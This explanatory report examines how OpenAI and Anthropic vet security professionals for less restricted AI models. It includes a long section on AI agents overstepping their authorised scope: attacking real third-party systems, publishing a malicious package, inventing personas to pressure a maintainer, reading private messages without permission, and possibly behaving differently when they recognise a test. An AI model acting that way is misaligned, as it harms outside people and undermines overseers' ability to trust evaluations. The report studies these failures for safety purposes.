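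In its September email, Anthropic warned that even approved users "may occasionally encounter blocks on legitimate work" and gave them a form for reporting such blocks, but it didn't say how often to expect them. The reports could partly answer that, although people who switch to another model won't fill in the form.

A developer could get a much better measurement by mixing requests from testers whose clients have confirmed the job with requests from accounts it has closed for real attacks, then running them all through its current safeguards. The results would show how often the safeguards stop a defender and how often they miss an attacker. The competition study estimates the first rate, but only for old models, and OpenAI's completion test estimates neither.

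### A worked example with invented rates

A stricter filter will usually catch more attackers, but it will also block more defenders. How good this tradeoff is depends heavily on what share of users are attackers.

To take an example with invented figures, suppose a model receives 10,000 requests for help with exploits in a week, 50 from attackers and 9,950 from authorized defenders. The developer can choose between a lenient filter and a strict one.

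| Invented figures | Lenient filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' requests blocked | 80% | 98% |
| Defenders' requests blocked | 2% | 12% |
| Attackers' requests that get through | 10 | 1 |
| Defenders' requests blocked, in number | 199 | 1,194 |
| Attackers' share of all blocked requests | 17% | 4% |

The strict filter misses one attack request instead of ten, but it also blocks 995 more requests from defenders, or about 110 for each extra attack request it stops. Even with the lenient filter, most blocked requests come from defenders, because they far outnumber attackers.

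Whether the strict filter is worth it depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let p be the share of requests that come from attackers, A the average harm from an attack request that gets through, and D the average harm from blocking a defender. The strict filter catches 18 percentage points more of the attackers and blocks 10 points more of the defenders, so it is the better choice if

p × 0.18 × A > (1 − p) × 0.10 × D

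With p at 0.5%, A has to be more than about 110 times D. That could easily be true of a request for a new exploit chain against a popular browser, where one success might expose millions of people. It is less likely for help with a two-year-old flaw that has a published exploit, since the attacker could manage without the model and the defender may be testing whether a patch worked. A developer therefore has good reason to be strict about some requests and lenient about others, even from the same user.

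Which filter is better also depends on p. If attackers send 5% of the requests, A only has to be about 11 times D. A developer that doesn't know roughly how many of its users are attackers can't tell which filter is better, even if it has measured both error rates perfectly.

Real users try again after being blocked, which complicates the calculation. An attacker who makes ten attempts has an 89% chance of getting through the lenient filter at least once and an 18% chance of getting through the strict one, if each attempt is independent. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, because a filter that catches one wording will often catch a similar one, and the developer might close the account after ten blocked requests in a row. Even so, repeated attempts favor the strict filter more than the table suggests.

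Long tasks make false alarms worse for defenders, because even a small error rate per request adds up. An autonomous penetration test may need dozens of answers from the model. If a test needs 40, and the lenient filter has an independent 2% chance of wrongly blocking each one, about 55% of tests will hit at least one block. That may only be a nuisance to someone sitting at a keyboard. But when customers connect their own software to a model such as Astra, a flagged action stops the task, so more than half of their overnight tests could be unfinished in the morning.

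Checking users' identity and work in advance changes the calculation by changing p. Suppose only one in every 10,000 requests from approved accounts comes from an attacker. The strict filter is worth using on those accounts only if missing an attack does more than 5,500 times as much harm as blocking a defender. That is hard to argue for most security work, provided the checks do keep attackers out.

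## How verified-access programs work and whom they admit

In a verified-access program, a developer checks who its customers are and what they do, then relaxes some of a model's restrictions for those it approves. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such programs, which started small in 2026 and now have several tiers. The strictest checks are for users who want a model to help them attack a system.

### OpenAI's program from February to November 2026

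OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on February 5, together with a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone who wants to fix the flaws or from someone who wants to exploit them. Individuals could get fewer refusals by proving their identity. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, this meant submitting a photo of a government ID, which the identity-checking company Persona processed. A few organizations could get a more permissive model by invitation. OpenAI still prohibited all participants from stealing data, creating malware or testing systems without permission.

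In April, OpenAI set out to expand the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It added tiers, the highest of which gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less and to analyze compiled programs without their source code. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised clear, objective criteria and said it would automate the checks over time.

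Anthropic was then limiting its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 40 organizations. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* quotes OpenAI cyber researcher Fouad Matin as saying that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. But OpenAI was selective too. It gave GPT-5.4-Cyber first to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers, and in May it limited the preview of that model's successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to defenders of critical infrastructure.

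In August, OpenAI reorganized the program into two tiers. Daybreak Blue customers get fewer refusals from general-purpose models. Daybreak Red customers can also use models that OpenAI has trained for security work, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, requires separate approval on top of Red access. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI first offered the model to a small number of customers because of concerns that it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks if misused. OpenAI intends to extend it to all Red customers, according to Bot Mutiny. Until then, OpenAI is deciding case by case who gets its strongest security model, much as Anthropic did in April.

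### One flaw at three levels of access

A comparison that OpenAI published in May shows how much GPT-5.5's answers depend on the user's account. It used two short requests about the known flaw in React, the first of which asked for an exploit to check a repair. GPT-5.5 refused users with ordinary accounts, sometimes showing them a link to apply for Trusted Access, but gave approved users the exploit and a test server.

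The second request was to run the exploit against a named live website. This time GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined and offered instead to help check the user's own systems without exploiting them. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive of the three options, prepared the whole attack and tried it on the local test server.

The second request gave a web address but did not identify an owner, contract or scope. GPT-5.5-Cyber therefore had no more evidence of permission than the model that declined. OpenAI had in effect decided to allow the request when it approved the account.

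OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* recommends the first request, almost word for word, to newly approved organizations that want to test their access. OpenAI warns that a refusal doesn't prove the setup is wrong, since the request may have hit a limit that still applies to approved users.

### What it takes to join Daybreak

To get Daybreak Blue, an individual must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check, and use a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in and can't be fooled by a fake website. OpenAI also requires a second secure sign-in method and turns off password login and standard email recovery. Someone who loses the keys and the recovery codes may lose the account for good. The login and recovery rules make it much harder for a criminal to steal an approved account, which would be worth more than an ordinary one.

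After an organization fills in an intake form, Persona emails its contact to verify the business. OpenAI then makes its own checks and decides whether the organization qualifies for Blue, Red or both. Red customers must use single sign-on, which lets an employer control all its staff's logins in one place. For GPT-6 Cyber, customers who connect their own software must also, by default, restrict it to network addresses on an approved list.

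After an organization is approved, an administrator still has to turn Daybreak on for particular people or projects. Someone using Codex through a ChatGPT login must also switch it on before making a request. This keeps the relaxed safeguards away from employees who don't need them.

Blue has become less useful as OpenAI has released stronger models. Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but they have the same safeguards as everyone else on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI said in November that it was working on extending reduced refusals on the first Astra to Blue users. By the end of the month, it had done so only for those whose organization also has Red approval, so an independent researcher with Blue still gets the standard version.

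OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Buying more from OpenAI doesn't guarantee admission. The last criterion is hard to reconcile with the objective criteria OpenAI promised in April. It favors a company that protects millions of customers over a school district that only wants to secure its own network.

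### Anthropic's path from Glasswing to three tiers

Anthropic began with two separate programs. One of them, Project Glasswing, gave selected organizations access to Mythos, its most capable family of models for cyber work. The program started in April with about 50 members, according to Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026). In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in 15 countries, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*. The new members had to meet Anthropic's security criteria. Anthropic wrote at the time that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of the model's cyber abilities, and that to its knowledge no other developer had either.

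The other program was the original Cyber Verification Program, which was free to join and had a single level of access. Anthropic relaxed its safeguards for approved professionals using the weaker Opus and Sonnet models, provided they let it retain their data. For several months, defenders in this larger program had no access to Mythos, which was limited to a smaller group.

Anthropic first narrowed this gap in August by letting business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also promised wider access to the model itself. On October 6, the company merged its two programs. Ordinary accounts aren't enough for security professionals because, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on the company's generally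 available models "block most cyber work".

Glasswing members found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The figure comes from a survey of a limited number of members, and Anthropic thinks it is an undercount. If it is even roughly right, limiting the model to 200 organizations did not keep discovery slow, and the shortage of people to check and install fixes was already the bigger problem.

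The new program has three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether reported flaws are real. Red Team Access, which is open only to organizations, adds authorized penetration testing and exploit development. Specialized Access is for research into the most severe techniques and for authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids, flight operating systems and the infrastructure that moves money between banks.

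### Seats, evidence and security controls

Anthropic currently limits Red Team Access to 75 people per organization and Specialized Access to 25, according to its help page *Cyber Verification Program*. Every administrator of the account counts towards the limit. If an organization using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access until the number is back within the limit. Defense Access has no default limit for organizations, but an individual's approval covers only that person.

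Defense applicants describe their security work and go through an identity check, or a business check for organizations. Individuals show a physical government ID and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic asks much more of Red Team applicants, and the evidence they provide depends on the type of organization.

A company's own red team must show that the company takes security seriously, for example with the cybersecurity section of its annual report, an audit certificate, or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. The team must name its leader and approximate size, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also needs testers with offensive security certificates, published work, or a redacted report from an earlier test.

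The closest the program comes to checking authorization is the company's confirmation that it has a procedure for approving tests. The company doesn't send Anthropic the approval for each test.

The technical requirements also rise by tier. Defense applicants need multifactor authentication and must replace their API keys (the passwords that let software use the model) every seven days. From December 15, 2026, they must use phishing-resistant logins and stop using long-lived API keys. Red Team applicants must already have phishing-resistant logins, devices under the organization's control, limits on outgoing network traffic, and background checks on staff. Specialized applicants also need single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices.

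Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though heavy demand is currently slowing Red Team reviews. It sets no target for Specialized Access. Applicants who qualify only for a lower tier can use it while Anthropic reviews the rest of their application, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

Members normally have to let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse. Organizations that already have an exemption for its strongest models can use the program for internal work without data retention. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), from the French trade press, describes the deal as closer surveillance in exchange for access without filters. This slightly overstates the access, because Anthropic adjusts the filters by tier rather than removing them.

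Every tier forbids mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), damage in the physical world, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious purpose. A few of these bans affect legitimate testers. For example, the ban on denial-of-service attacks applies even when a client consents to one to find out whether its website would survive a flood of traffic.

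### Comparing the two programs

Both developers vet customers before granting access and monitor them afterwards. Anthropic publishes much more detailed evidence requirements, while OpenAI leaves more to its own review.

| Tier | Whom the developer checks | What users gain | Monitoring | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Fewer refusals, mostly on models older or weaker than Astra | OpenAI monitors use; no exemption from data retention by default | OpenAI |
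| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations, with rare exceptions | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and fewer refusals on the Astra models | As for Blue, with single sign-on | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Red customers, one by one | OpenAI's strongest security model | As for Red; API projects exempt from data retention generally need a separate safety-processing setup | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organizations | Mythos for defensive work | Data retention, with people reviewing automated alerts | Anthropic |
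| Anthropic, Red Team | Organizations, up to 75 users each | Penetration testing and exploit development | As for Defense | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organizations, up to 25 users each | Attacks on critical systems and the most severe techniques | As for Defense | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government |

In April 2025 Google introduced Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental security model, and offered it free to selected organizations, professionals and nonprofits for research.

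Buying OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through a big cloud company doesn't exempt customers from the vetting. Daybreak customers on Amazon still need OpenAI's approval, and Claude customers on Google or Microsoft have to link their cloud account to an application with Anthropic.

### Six applicants

A large bank's red team should have little trouble getting access. The bank can prove it has a security program with its annual report or an existing audit, and the team probably includes certified testers. The bank can apply to OpenAI for Red and then for GPT-6 Cyber. Most of the team's work would fit Anthropic's Red Team tier, but testing the systems that transfer money between banks would require Specialized Access and a review involving the US government.

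A two-person testing firm has enough evidence for Anthropic's Red Team tier if the public CVE catalog recently credited it by name with finding a flaw, or if it holds a professional accreditation. Otherwise, the firm must have existed for at least a year, describe its services publicly, document a recent job, and employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, so both partners need one. The firm must also meet the same security requirements as a bank.

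Even then, the firm can use its approval only on its own systems and for independent research such as bug bounties. Client work, presumably its source of income, needs a separate approval as a "managed service". The firm's staff must operate the model themselves and review everything before the client sees it. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications in about a week.

OpenAI's rules are harder for this firm to interpret. Daybreak customers may test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, which a client's contract would provide. But OpenAI limits Daybreak to internal work and excludes "externally offered security services", which is what the firm sells. It directs customers with externally facing work to a separate partner program. The firm would be wise to get a clear answer from OpenAI before using Daybreak on a client's network.

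An independent bug hunter can get Anthropic's Defense Access quickly and use it for bounties, as long as the work stays within each bounty's rules. The hunter can confirm that a flaw is real, but developing exploits requires the Red Team tier, which is closed to individuals. OpenAI also normally excludes individuals from its Red tier. It would not admit an anonymous teenager at all, even one with a company's permission to test its website, because it requires proof of identity and a minimum age of 18.

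An open-source maintainer may not need special access for routine repairs, since both developers let ordinary users review their own code and patch known problems. Defense Access helps when the maintainer has to work out which of a hundred reports are real. If judging a flaw's severity requires a full exploit, the maintainer needs Red Team access, which is unavailable unless the project has an organization behind it that can apply.

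A foreign power company would probably start with Defense Access, which Anthropic considers suitable for most operators of critical infrastructure. To have its own red team attack its office network, the company would also need to show that it is listed in its sector's registry. Testing the grid's control systems is Specialized work. If the company hires outside testers instead, Anthropic wants the testing firm to apply.

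The company's location could count against it. In October, Anthropic listed reasons it might refuse an organization, including the legal environment it operates in and the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities to another use or compel the organization to share access. A state-owned utility in a country whose security services can demand access to company systems would be a hard case, even if the utility were honest. OpenAI's help pages for Daybreak contain no nationality rule, but OpenAI can weigh the same risks in its review.

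Verified access is hardest to get for vendors of autonomous testing software, because their customers are the ones who want to use the model. Anthropic will approve a vendor's in-house research. Escape, which sells automated offensive testing, announced in August that it had joined the earlier version of the program for its own research. In October, however, Anthropic wasn't yet reviewing any products. By early December it had begun accepting applications for defensive products whose customers can neither direct the model nor see its raw output, and it required data retention for them. It doesn't yet accept products whose customers can prompt the model.

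A tool that attacks a customer's network seems to fall outside both open categories. Penetration testing goes beyond Defense Access, the only tier open to products, even if the customer only presses a start button. The vendor could instead run the tests as a managed service, with employees reviewing the results, but customers would then have to wait for the vendor's staff, which gives up much of the advantage of autonomous testing. OpenAI prohibits customers from embedding Daybreak in products they sell, but it invites security companies to become partners and build its cyber models into their offerings, so this vendor may have a better chance of getting access through OpenAI.

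### Do the rules favor large, certified and American organizations?

O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that vetted access protects companies that can afford expensive compliance, while the open-source projects those companies depend on have no comparable budget. Independent maintainers also receive large numbers of findings from other people's automated tools. O'Shei accepts that a head start for selected defenders is useful, but doubts that it prepares everyone else for when equivalent models are widely available.

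The early membership supports part of this complaint. In *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI named 17 organizations that had signed up, all headquartered in the United States. Seven are banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, and most of the rest are large technology or security companies. At the same time, OpenAI granted free usage to smaller security firms such as Trail of Bits and Calif. The list suggests who got in early, but it is a poor guide to the full membership because OpenAI was already planning to admit thousands of individuals.

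Anthropic accepts published research from an in-house team in place of a certificate, and a testing firm can qualify with one CVE credit. For small applicants, the security controls are probably a bigger obstacle than certificates. A bank already has company-controlled devices and background checks, whereas two people working from home on their own laptops would have to set all this up. The controls make sense because access would be easy to steal from a small firm with weak security, but they favor organizations that have already spent money on compliance.

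Both developers have tried to reach defenders who can't meet these demands, most directly through individual tiers, which exclude exploit development. In October, Anthropic (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly checks participating open-source projects with Anthropic's strongest models, and a program that sends models and engineers to defenders of critical infrastructure. In August, it had set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security.

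OpenAI's offer is far larger, with $1 billion committed to subsidized Daybreak access over six months, 100 times the $10 million in credits it announced in February. Open-source maintainers, nonprofits, community banks, companies that run critical infrastructure, and governments below the national level can apply. According to OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, applying guarantees neither funding nor access to a model. Credits pay for usage but don't change anyone's tier, so a lone maintainer could receive thousands of dollars' worth and still be unable to apply for Red.

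Help from experts may do more for such a maintainer than direct access. OpenAI's Patch the Planet now covers 65 open-source projects. It has identified 1,885 issues and produced 661 patches, of which maintainers have accepted 458 (69%). They get tested repairs without having to learn to run a security model. But OpenAI and its partners decide which projects to help, and 65 is a tiny share of the projects that other software depends on.

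The complaint about American organizations is hardest to answer for Specialized Access. Anthropic reviews every applicant in depth with the US government, and applicants have to explain which activities they can't carry out in the Red Team tier. A foreign grid operator would presumably have to tell US officials something about how it tests its most sensitive systems. Anthropic doesn't say whether those officials can veto an application. Existing Glasswing members move into Specialized Access without new approval for current models, which gives foreign members an advantage over later applicants from the same countries.

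US government involvement is useful because the government may know about foreign front companies or espionage that a private developer would miss. It also makes access to the strongest defensive tools depend partly on a country's relations with the United States. CyberMaterial, a security news site, mentioned in June continuing debates over export controls after complications with Mythos, but gave few details. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organizations eligible, both in the United States and abroad.

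Anthropic is also more cautious about contractors, American or foreign, that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because those customers might repurpose the model's abilities. A testing firm that works mostly for a defense ministry could therefore have excellent credentials and valid permission for every test and still find it harder to get access than a firm that tests online shops.

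## What can go wrong after access is granted

When a developer approves a security team, it judges the people and their employer. Someone the developer never checked may still use the account, or an approved tester may give the model a lawful job and the model may attack a system outside that job. The developer's logs could look much the same in both cases, showing an approved account attacking a third party's system.

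### How access reaches the wrong person

The simplest thing that can go wrong is theft of an approved tester's login or API key. The thief gets the same relaxed safeguards as the tester, which is why OpenAI and Anthropic have strict sign-in rules for these accounts. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139, which had used stolen customer credentials to get into AI services and then sold the access to others, who used it to make harmful images.

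An approved customer can also resell access. A small testing firm short of money could rent a seat to an outsider, and strict sign-in rules wouldn't prevent this because the firm would help the outsider sign in. The developer could look for accounts that work on many unrelated targets, but honest testing firms also have many unrelated clients.

A dishonest insider can misuse verified access without sharing the account. Someone with Peter Williams's job would look like an ideal applicant. He was the general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the defense contractor L3Harris that develops hacking tools for the United States and its allies. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight exploit components and selling them to a Russian broker.

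Compelled access is probably the hardest to detect. A government can order a company to hand over what it finds, and the company may have no lawful way to refuse. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report newly discovered flaws in them to its industry ministry within two days. A manufacturer there that checked its own products with an AI model would have to report any flaws it found, and the model's developer would see only ordinary defensive work.

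In the best-known case of 2026, a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced that it would limit the model to selected companies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). The group used the credentials of a member who worked as a contractor for Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. They were still using the model regularly when the story came out on April 21. Anthropic said it was investigating, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

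The group got access through an outside contractor for Anthropic, not a customer, so vetting customers more carefully wouldn't have prevented it. The group reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. That is reassuring about this group, but it also means that a monitor for dangerous requests would have had little to flag.

### Cobalt Strike's pirated copies

Cobalt Strike, first released in 2012, is software that lets a red team control machines it has broken into, as a real intruder would. Its owner, Fortra, sells it only to buyers it has vetted, but criminals obtained copies, removed the license checks and shared the software. Microsoft says attackers used pirated copies against Ireland's health service and the government of Costa Rica. Microsoft also linked ransomware associated with such copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organizations in over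 19 countries.

The crackdown came more than ten years after the software's release. In April 2023 Microsoft, Fortra and a healthcare security group obtained an American court order that let them disrupt servers running pirated copies. In June 2024 police forces led by Britain's National Crime Agency told service providers in 27 countries about 690 internet addresses linked to criminal use, and 593 of them (86%) were offline by the end of the week. Fortra said in March 2025 that the number of unauthorized copies it saw in use had fallen by 80% in two years. Some criminals had moved to similar tools by then, so attacks may have fallen by much less.

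Fortra could not switch off a pirated copy of Cobalt Strike because it ran on the criminal's own machines. A hosted model runs on computers its developer controls. If OpenAI considers a customer's activity unsafe, it can block the answer, send the request to a weaker model or refer the account for enforcement. A stolen account is therefore worth much less than a pirated copy of Cobalt Strike, provided the developer notices the theft.

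This advantage disappears if someone steals the model's files, which would circulate much as the pirated software did. OpenAI encrypts Astra's files partly for this reason. Closing an account also doesn't take back what the model has already written. A finished exploit works without the model that wrote it, and Williams's buyer needed only the exploits.

### Staying in scope

Scope-keeping means doing only what the authorization covers, throughout a job. It is a different skill from refusing bad requests, because the model has to keep making the right choices after it has properly accepted a job, not just judge whether to accept it.

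Suppose a client hires a firm to test its network, and the firm's agent finds that the quickest route to the domain controller runs through a supplier's server. The firm's request was lawful, so a filter that checks only requests would not block it. The agent has to recognize that the server belongs to someone else and leave it alone, even if every other route has failed. Security models are trained to refuse less, so they take on more jobs in which this can happen.

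In 2025, Lin and colleagues ran agents on a university network, and the agents never left it. But in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed tests in which more capable models attacked outsiders.

### Test agents that reached real systems

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The agents had been working on difficult problems from ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark. They attacked Hugging Face in pursuit of that task, though nobody had asked them to.

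On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three cases of its own, found by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. It later found a fourth, from January 2026, in transcripts the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The same outside partner had built all the tests. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on.

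In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a real security vendor's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it worked out that they were real.

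AISI's case differs because the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against outside people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

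In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases only an alert person had prevented it.

### Were these failures of the tests or the models?

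The testers made mistakes. None of the four prompts in Anthropic's cases listed the systems in scope. AISI had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone, and some of its prompts wrongly implied that the challenge had no solution within the rules. It also had no monitor built to watch the runs in real time. Its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on July 28, three days after the behavior began, and stopped everything within about an hour.

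In July, Anthropic described its cases as closer to operational failures than to model failures, because Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the internet it could see was simulated. Anthropic has since changed its mind. Its researchers reran the Mythos 5 case from various points and gave the model clearer evidence that the targets were real. The model kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue and was reckless about possible harm.

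In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI investigators Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that Mythos 5 often attacked in simulated versions of the incident, even in cases where, if asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other developers' models.

Opus 4.7 recognized in its reasoning that the company was real, but made the more ordinary error of assuming, without checking, that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A tester could avoid some failures like this by writing the scope into the instructions.

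Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It also found that the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, its generally available model, would have blocked the three main cases. Both points offer little reassurance to an approved penetration tester, who does tell the model to attack and may have asked for verified access precisely to avoid those classifiers. According to iTnews, the invited users of Mythos 5 had access without the classifiers when AISI published its report, though Anthropic now adjusts its filters by tier.

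Anthropic's new live monitors may help, since they reliably caught these behaviors in the company's tests. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the PyPI case because they also relied on Mythos 5's claim that it was in a simulation.

### OpenAI's honeypot test

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built ExploitGym Honeypot to test whether models attack only what they are authorized to attack. OpenAI chose some of the hardest ExploitGym problems, many of them perhaps impossible for current models, and placed a second copy of the hidden answer in a nearby service that the model had no permission to attack. Breaking into that service takes work but is far easier than solving the assigned problem. A model passes if it leaves the service alone, however often its legitimate attempts fail.

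Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reports that without safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber went out of bounds in 5.51% of graded runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. With OpenAI's deployment instructions, GPT-6 Cyber's rate was zero. In a separate round of the test two months earlier, Astra never attacked the bait, even though it solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs.

AISI tested Astra in a scenario closer to its own incident, a simulated hard hacking challenge in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the outside world so that nobody could be hurt. OpenAI published the results in Astra's system card.

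| Test and model | Conditions | Out of scope | Expected in 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot, GPT-5.6-Cyber | No safety instructions | 5.51% | 5,510 |
| Honeypot, GPT-6 Cyber | No safety instructions | 0.07% | 70 |
| Honeypot, GPT-6 Cyber | With safety instructions | 0% | Unknown |
| Honeypot, Astra | No cyber safeguards | 0% | Unknown |
| AISI simulation, Astra | Internet use not mentioned | 60 of 499 (12%) | About 12,000 |
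| AISI simulation, Astra | Internet use more explicitly forbidden | 2 of 500 (0.4%) | 400 |

Astra passed the honeypot test perfectly but still attacked outsiders in 12% of AISI's first set of runs. The honeypot contains only two planted services, and a model that leaves those alone may still go out of scope in other ways. In AISI's second set, a clearer rule cut the rate thirtyfold, which is strong evidence for writing down the scope, but it didn't eliminate the problem. In a group of runs that AISI picked as likely to go wrong, Astra's reasoning addressed the scope every time, and Astra often violated it anyway.

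Models can exceed their authority in everyday work too. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with Astra and found 34 serious cases. In one, a user had asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra used a running service's secret key to read Slack messages without asking the user, who had authorized only the repair.

### What a rate of 0.07% means

At 0.07%, a model would go out of bounds about 70 times in 100,000 runs. A firm that ran 200 jobs a year would have about a 13% chance of at least one such run:

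1 − (1 − 0.0007)^200 ≈ 0.13

At GPT-5.6-Cyber's rate, at least one would be almost certain. Real rates could be much lower, because OpenAI chose unusually hard problems and put a tempting target beside each one. They could also be higher, because a real network may be next to dozens of systems that belong to someone else.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, and they may not be. Opus 4.7 attacked the same wrong company in four separate runs. If something about a client's network misleads the model once, it may well do so every night, so the 70 bad runs could hit the same few outside companies repeatedly.

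A model that strays in none of n independent runs could still plausibly have a true rate of straying as high as about 3/n. After 1,400 clean runs, that limit would be about 0.2%. A model with a true rate of 0.07% would stray in none of 1,400 runs more than a third of the time. Unless the test had far more than 1,400 runs, GPT-6 Cyber's zero with safety instructions is weak evidence that the instructions helped, and Astra's zero doesn't show that it is safer than GPT-6 Cyber.

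The result is even weaker evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested, because it may leave the bait alone when it expects someone to grade the run. Suppose, hypothetically, that GPT-6 Cyber recognized the bait in 90% of runs and committed no violations in those. All its violations would then come from the other 10%, at a rate of 0.7%. On real jobs, where there is no bait to recognize, that would mean violations in 700 of every 100,000 runs instead of 70.

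OpenAI found that models reasoned about how they were being tested far more in the honeypot test than in replayed staff work. Astra mostly reasoned about whether the task was deliberately impossible, while GPT-5.6 Sol also reasoned about how the honeypot was built. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran separate tests for deception, in which Astra mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it was set to reason. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior under those conditions were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

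Recognizing a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra sometimes noticed flaws in AISI's simulation, and if it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the setting was simulated, the 12% would be weak evidence about its behavior in real jobs. But two of the Claude models in the July cases, Mythos 5 and the unreleased research model, also called their surroundings simulated when they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behavior in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions the simulation.

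### Who answers for an agent that strays

So far the organizations running the tests have dealt with the consequences. Anthropic notified the parties affected by its four cases and has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before running its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. AISI worked with GitHub, which hosts the project that Mythos 5 targeted, to remove what the agents had left there. Anthropic and AISI also asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an independent review. These steps do not settle who would pay if an approved tester's agent damaged a stranger's business.

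If the model strays into a third party's system, the tester's contract is little help, because the third party never signed it. Criminal law may not fit either. The main American hacking law and the basic British offense both depend on what the person intended or knew, so a tester who set a proper scope and left the model running unattended could argue that neither applies. That argument is weaker if the developer has published how often the model strays outside its scope, since the tester then ran the job knowing the risk.

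A California law in force since January 2026 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law leaves open how to divide the blame. In Anthropic's cases, the partner had built the tests, Anthropic had approved and run them, and the models had proceeded despite signs that the targets were real. With a commercial testing tool, the client who supplied the address list and the company that built the scaffold could also be at fault.

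A victim also has to find out whose agent broke in. Anthropic didn't find its January case until August, even though it had the full transcripts. A company that discovers an intruder in its network has only its own logs, so it would need the tester or the developer to come forward.

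## Ways to separate defense from attack without vetting every user

Vetting takes time, leaves out many small defenders and doesn't stop an approved account from attacking the wrong system. Developers can instead restrict what a model will do, what it returns or what it may attack. They can also delay its general release, and governments can add their own rules.

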